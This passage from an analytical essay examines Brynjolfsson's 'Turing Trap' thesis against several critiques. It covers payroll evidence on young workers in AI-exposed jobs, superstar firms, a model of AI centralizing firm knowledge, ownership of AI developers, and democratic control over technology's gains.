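If machines could invent as well as produce, an economy could grow without limit while most people had nothing to bargain with. Firms would also have less financial reason to choose augmentation. This possibility weakens Brynjolfsson's claim that augmentation creates more value, but not his warning about power.

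### Whether the distinction predicts jobs

Thierer doubts that anyone can forecast how technology will affect work. He points to a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation. Over most of the following decade, the country added 16 million jobs. Employment among insurance underwriters, whom the study had placed at the highest risk, grew by 16.4 percent.

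That record is a good reason to distrust predictions of mass unemployment. But Thierer's essay does not discuss the Turing Trap, and Brynjolfsson's warning is mainly about wages and bargaining power. Job counts also leave out how less educated Americans' real earnings have stagnated or fallen since 1980, a trend that Acemoglu's essay in the same volume attributes to automation.

Brynjolfsson has since used payroll records to look for a difference between the effects of automation and augmentation on workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, and that the losses were concentrated where AI automates work. Their August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP.

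The revision finds no widespread job loss. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little.

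Exposure scores alone are not enough to test Brynjolfsson's distinction between automation and augmentation. Goldfarb pointed out in the Justified Posteriors interview that a widely used score, the main one in this study, identifies jobs that AI may change, whether as a substitute or a complement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore add data from the Anthropic index of AI use, which labels conversations with the company's Claude models as "automative" or "augmentative," roughly according to whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model.

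They then estimate how each kind of use relates to employment while holding the other kind and total use constant. With usage data from March 2025, they find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use. With data from three later releases, the difference is about 8 points. The link weakens with age and nearly disappears among workers over 40.

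The August 2026 version keeps the result for automation, but the result for augmentation is weaker. Among the youngest workers, augmenting use has no statistically clear relationship with employment in either dataset. Among workers aged 41 to 49, it is associated with employment growth about 2.4 points higher in both.

The revision renames augmenting use "complementary," but the index records only how people use AI. Calling that use complementary presupposes the effect on labor demand that the employment data are supposed to test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers existing tasks and only partly captures new products and new kinds of work, where they expect complementarity to be strongest.

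Other researchers question whether AI caused the decline at all. The revision cites work by Morgan Frank and colleagues, who found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, and by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who attribute much of the pattern to remote work. In the ADP data, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations remains after an adjustment for remote work, but an adjustment for education cuts it from 18 points to 9. A large government survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. However, SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute where Brynjolfsson is a fellow, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. The study itself presents its findings as descriptive, not as proof of cause.

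The findings seem to conflict with the Turing Transformation, which should open jobs to people who lack experience. Young workers have lost ground in customer support, even though the call-center assistant helped novices most. One possible explanation is that if each new agent can resolve more problems and customers do not bring many more, the company needs fewer new agents. The study does not refute the model, because it sorts people by age and occupation and cannot show whether workers without a rare skill found better jobs elsewhere. But Goldfarb himself said in the interview that automating top earners' tasks "could" empower everyone else, and that this had not really happened yet.

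Brynjolfsson seems not to have replied directly to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. His 2024 essay does not discuss their model, and the 2026 study thanks Gans for feedback but does not cite the rebuttal. It does cite Autor and Thompson, and suggests that pay may have changed so little because AI is replacing expert and inexpert tasks at once, with opposite effects on wages. It also suggests that wages may be slow to adjust.

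## Whether human-like AI is what concentrates wealth and power

Even where automation lowers pay, human-like AI may not be the cause of concentrated wealth and power. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb point to earlier technologies that widened inequality without imitating humans. Other writers blame large firms, the ownership of AI, or politics.

### Computers and the internet

Computers process information in ways that people cannot, and the internet carries data between millions of devices. Both therefore look more like augmentation than automation, yet both raised inequality. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb cite research by David Autor and others that found computers polarized American wages. Guy Michaels and colleagues studied eleven countries and found that high-wage and low-wage work grew at the expense of middle-wage work. Erling Barth and colleagues matched census data on firms' software spending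 with their employees' pay and found that software raised the earnings of high-wage workers more than those of low-wage workers. Studies of the internet also found that people and places at the top of the income distribution gained most.

Goldfarb repeated the point on the Justified Posteriors podcast. He hypothesizes that computers augmented people who are good at abstract thinking, who were already doing well, and left others with fairly stagnant incomes.

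The counterexample is imperfect because computers also took over routine work in bookkeeping, offices and factories, so some of the rise in inequality may have come from automation. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledge that many people describe computerization as automation, and they decline to take a strong stand on how to classify it. The internet is a better example because it replaced few specific tasks.

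History provides stronger evidence against the claim that human-like AI is to blame. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson calls changes in the use of technology the "single biggest explanation" for the forty-year fall in pay among Americans with only a high school education. For most of those years, machines could imitate people in very few tasks. The software that displaced bookkeepers, for example, did not resemble a human bookkeeper. His main evidence that technology can hurt workers therefore comes largely from machines that were not human-like.

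Brynjolfsson expects people with skills that machines cannot easily replace to gain more than everyone else, but he attributes this to machines taking over more tasks. If Goldfarb's hypothesis is right, machines that only help people can have the same effect when they help the best-paid workers most. That would contradict the essay's general claim that augmentation spreads the gains.

### The rise of large firms

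Seth Benzell, who co-hosts the podcast and has written a paper with Brynjolfsson, offered Goldfarb another explanation for growing inequality. He said the internet put the corner store into competition with Amazon, and that Amazon won, along with whoever supplied what it needed. His co-host Andrey Fradkin thought both explanations must be true, and Goldfarb agreed that inequality had grown both within firms and between them.

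Economists call such winners superstar firms. Autor and other colleagues argued in 2020 that the growth of these firms can reduce labor's share of income even if no firm replaces any workers. Suppose two firms each earn $100. One pays its workers $70 and the other pays $40, so labor receives 55 percent of the total. If customers move to the second firm until it earns $160 and the first earns $40, labor's share falls to 46 percent, even though each firm still pays workers the same fraction of its income.

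Brynjolfsson's essay cites the falling labor share as a sign that technology is leaving workers behind. The more of the fall superstar firms caused, the weaker it is as evidence about automation. But he also cites research on superstar firms, some of it his own, so he does not treat them as a rival explanation.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, collect evidence that American business has become more concentrated. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Across the private sector, the comparable measure has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mainly in sales rather than employees.

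These figures do not show that large firms overcharge customers or underpay workers, since a chain can also grow by being cheaper. Most of the growth also came before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems.

### Codified knowledge and central control

Their paper also gives the fullest version of Brynjolfsson's argument that AI concentrates power by turning what people know into something a company can own. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because nobody can gather everything people know about their local circumstances.

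The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to invest, which no contract can fully specify, and afterward they divide the income. Each party's share depends on how much it adds to every group that could form. Owning a café gives a manager a larger share, because the manager could then run it without headquarters.

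Suppose only the manager can know the neighborhood's tastes, and the café is worth nothing without that knowledge. Total income is higher if the manager owns the café, because ownership gives the manager more reason to learn what customers want, while headquarters would work no harder if it owned the café instead. This restates Hayek's argument in terms of incomplete contracts.

If AI can record the manager's knowledge, headquarters can own that too. Central ownership is then sure to produce more income when:

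λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the gain from coordination. If λ is 2, a manager's extra effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other quantity, α, is the fraction of the value of that effort that the manager could obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so a λ of 2 is enough. The number 3 appears because the rule for dividing income gives three times as much weight to what a manager can produce alone as to what the manager and headquarters can produce as a pair.

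Headquarters must also be able to handle all the information it receives. If a chain has N similar cafés and headquarters can process information from only K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten cafés and the same values of λ and α, headquarters meets this condition only if it can process information from at least seven. AI could raise that number from, say, four to ten. (Central ownership may still be better when the condition fails, but the model no longer guarantees it.)

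Only part of this argument concerns human-like AI. A system that learns a manager's judgment copies a human ability, but in the model, a system that follows hundreds of stores at once, which no person can do, also centralizes control. Brynjolfsson's later work therefore gives his critics another reason to doubt that imitation is the main problem. The problem also looks harder to solve, because in the model centralization can raise total income. Firms would then have a reason to centralize even if the tax code treated labor and capital equally.

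Older software has already had this effect in some companies. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock. These cases show that the mechanism is real, but they don't establish how common it is.

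In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local businesses. In a franchise, much of the hard-to-record knowledge about marketing and supply chains is held at headquarters, while a manual already covers many local decisions. An AI that made the central knowledge available to everyone could let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without a parent company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that their argument allows for this, but they expect headquarters to keep its advantage where coordination matters a great deal.

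Goldfarb adds that platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools that once required a large organization. Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see such a company as centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralization. These companies could take business from large corporations and so spread decisions more widely. But each would have a single owner and no other staff to pay, so wealth could still become more concentrated.

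How much AI concentrates wealth and power depends on what it can learn. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* argues that AI cannot solve Hayek's knowledge problem, even within a firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and that laws may require human decisions, but they expect these cases to shrink as a share of the economy. On the podcast, Goldfarb predicted that AI would almost surely both centralize and decentralize decisions.

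### Who owns the AI

The Turing Transformation shows how much depends on who owns the AI. In the earlier example, three workers used AI to produce 3.6 units, and the AI cost 0.25 for each unit of the skilled task. If a single company sold the AI, it could charge 2/3, the highest price that firms would pay in the model.

| | AI price of 0.25 | AI price of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 3.6 | 3.6 |
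| Payment for AI | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Left for the three workers | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Earnings of each worker | 0.90 | 0.40 |

At the higher price, each worker earns only what self-employment would pay. If the AI costs the seller 0.25 per unit to run, the seller makes a profit of 1.5, which equals what the workers lose. The model assumes that all three workers use the AI. The skilled worker might do better by performing both tasks without it, as before, but the other two would gain nothing from the AI.

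The machine performs the same task at either price, so automation alone does not determine who benefits. Augmentation doesn't either. Suppose a tool raises the value of a person's work from $20 an hour to $50. If only one company sells the tool, that company can charge $30 an hour for it, leaving the worker no better off. But the company earns nothing from the tool if nobody uses it, so workers who acted together could refuse to pay that much. They could not do this if the machine worked by itself. This supports Brynjolfsson's view that being indispensable gives people power, although they may be unable to use that power against a monopoly.

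Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb leave open whether AI companies will have enough market power to capture the gains. Korinek raised the same concern with Brynjolfsson in the Brookings conversation. Brynjolfsson agreed that only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, and that this could concentrate control. He added that his Stanford colleague Percy Liang hoped such models would become a utility, like electricity, that smaller companies could build on.

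Ownership of the leading AI developers is narrow. By one estimate, on the blog New Savanna (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have raised over $150 billion, mostly from venture capital, private equity and foreign sovereign wealth funds. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said at Davos that AI's early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). The bottom half of Americans own about 1 percent of stock market wealth, according to the same article. Income is less unequal, but the top fifth of American households received 52 percent of it in 2024, according to a speech published by the BIS, an organization of central banks. A shift from wages to profits would therefore favor people who are already rich.

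AI developers can still compete with one another even if few people own them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. Goldfarb argues that such competition would limit the developers' power. It would hold down the price of AI, but if AI could do the common task too, cheap AI would still leave workers with little to bargain with. Market power would be an additional way for workers to lose, but the danger Brynjolfsson describes does not depend on it.

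### Politics and democratic control

Gonçalves thinks *The Turing Trap* blames Turing for the effects of an economic system. He asks why critics do not instead question the economic model that concentrates the wealth automation creates. He also asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, given that Brynjolfsson treats Amazon as an example of augmentation. In his view, the idea of a Turing Trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology.

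Turing can hardly be the original cause, since knitting frames displaced textile workers long before he wrote. But this objection is weaker against the essay than against its title, because Brynjolfsson blames the Turing test mainly for the habits of researchers and says managers and governments have their own reasons for favoring automation. He also calls for political and economic institutions that can withstand AI's growing power.

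The objection about democratic control is stronger. Brynjolfsson's specific proposals change what owners find profitable, but they leave the owners in charge. Gonçalves does not explain how democratic control would work, and a public owner could also choose to replace workers. But under democratic control, he argues, the public could decide who received the gains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig come close to this position when they write that the political danger of centralization depends less on centralization itself than on whether those with power are accountable.

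Acemoglu, speaking to Fortune (2026), also put institutions first. He distinguishes inclusive institutions, which broaden participation and reward innovation, from extractive ones, which concentrate power and take value from everyone else. He considers today's largest AI companies an almost perfect example of extractive institutions because of their concentrated ownership, influence over regulators, and collection of data and attention. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) dates America's concentration of wealth from its political turn to the right in the 1980s, and expects the existing oligarchy to steer AI in destructive directions.

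Michaels and colleagues found that middle-wage jobs shrank as a share of employment across eleven countries, so American politics cannot be the whole explanation. But their finding is about the mix of jobs, and countries with similar jobs can tax and share wealth very differently. Institutions could therefore explain much of the concentration of wealth even if technology explains much of the decline in middle-wage jobs.

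Whether this contradicts Brynjolfsson depends on the order of events. If institutions can stay fair after most people lose their economic importance, even full automation need not create a trap. But Brynjolfsson argues that the loss of bargaining power would itself corrupt those institutions. The economist Joseph Stiglitz shares part of this fear and told Fortune that AI could worsen both political and economic inequality. Krugman's account begins with politics, but political and economic inequality could each make the other worse.

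### Income without work

Korinek questioned a more basic assumption, that most people should keep earning their income from work. He suggested that people are made to work because societies are too stingy to share resources fairly. He said that economic models treat work as a burden and that paid labor has been the main source of income for only about 250 years. He asked whether AI should free people from labor instead of augmenting it.

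Brynjolfsson thought the disagreement was partly about words, since he too would like people to work because they enjoy it. But he warned that many people find meaning in work. He said that places where disability and welfare payments have replaced wages have some of the highest rates of death from suicide, alcohol and opioids. This is weak evidence against Korinek's proposal, because those places had also suffered economic decline, and a generous income for everyone might have different effects from payments to people who lost their jobs there.

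His main reply repeated the essay's warning that people who cannot strike depend on other people's generosity. The risk is real, but voting can also give people security. Retired people cannot strike, yet governments find it hard to cut their pensions because they vote. This protection lasts only while votes still count, so the new institutions that Brynjolfsson wants for a time when machines have made people dispensable would have to preserve the power of the vote. Korinek agreed that for now people should be able to earn a decent living from their jobs.

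Ownership could also give people bargaining power. In the theory that Brynjolfsson uses, this power comes from controlling an asset that production needs, and the asset does not have to be people's own knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention social wealth funds and universal dividends, without endorsing them, as ways to give more people a claim on AI's profits. But a claim on profits does not necessarily bring control. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went public in 2017, the shares it sold carried no votes. People who lived on dividends from similar shares in an AI company would own part of it but still depend on the decisions of those who controlled it.
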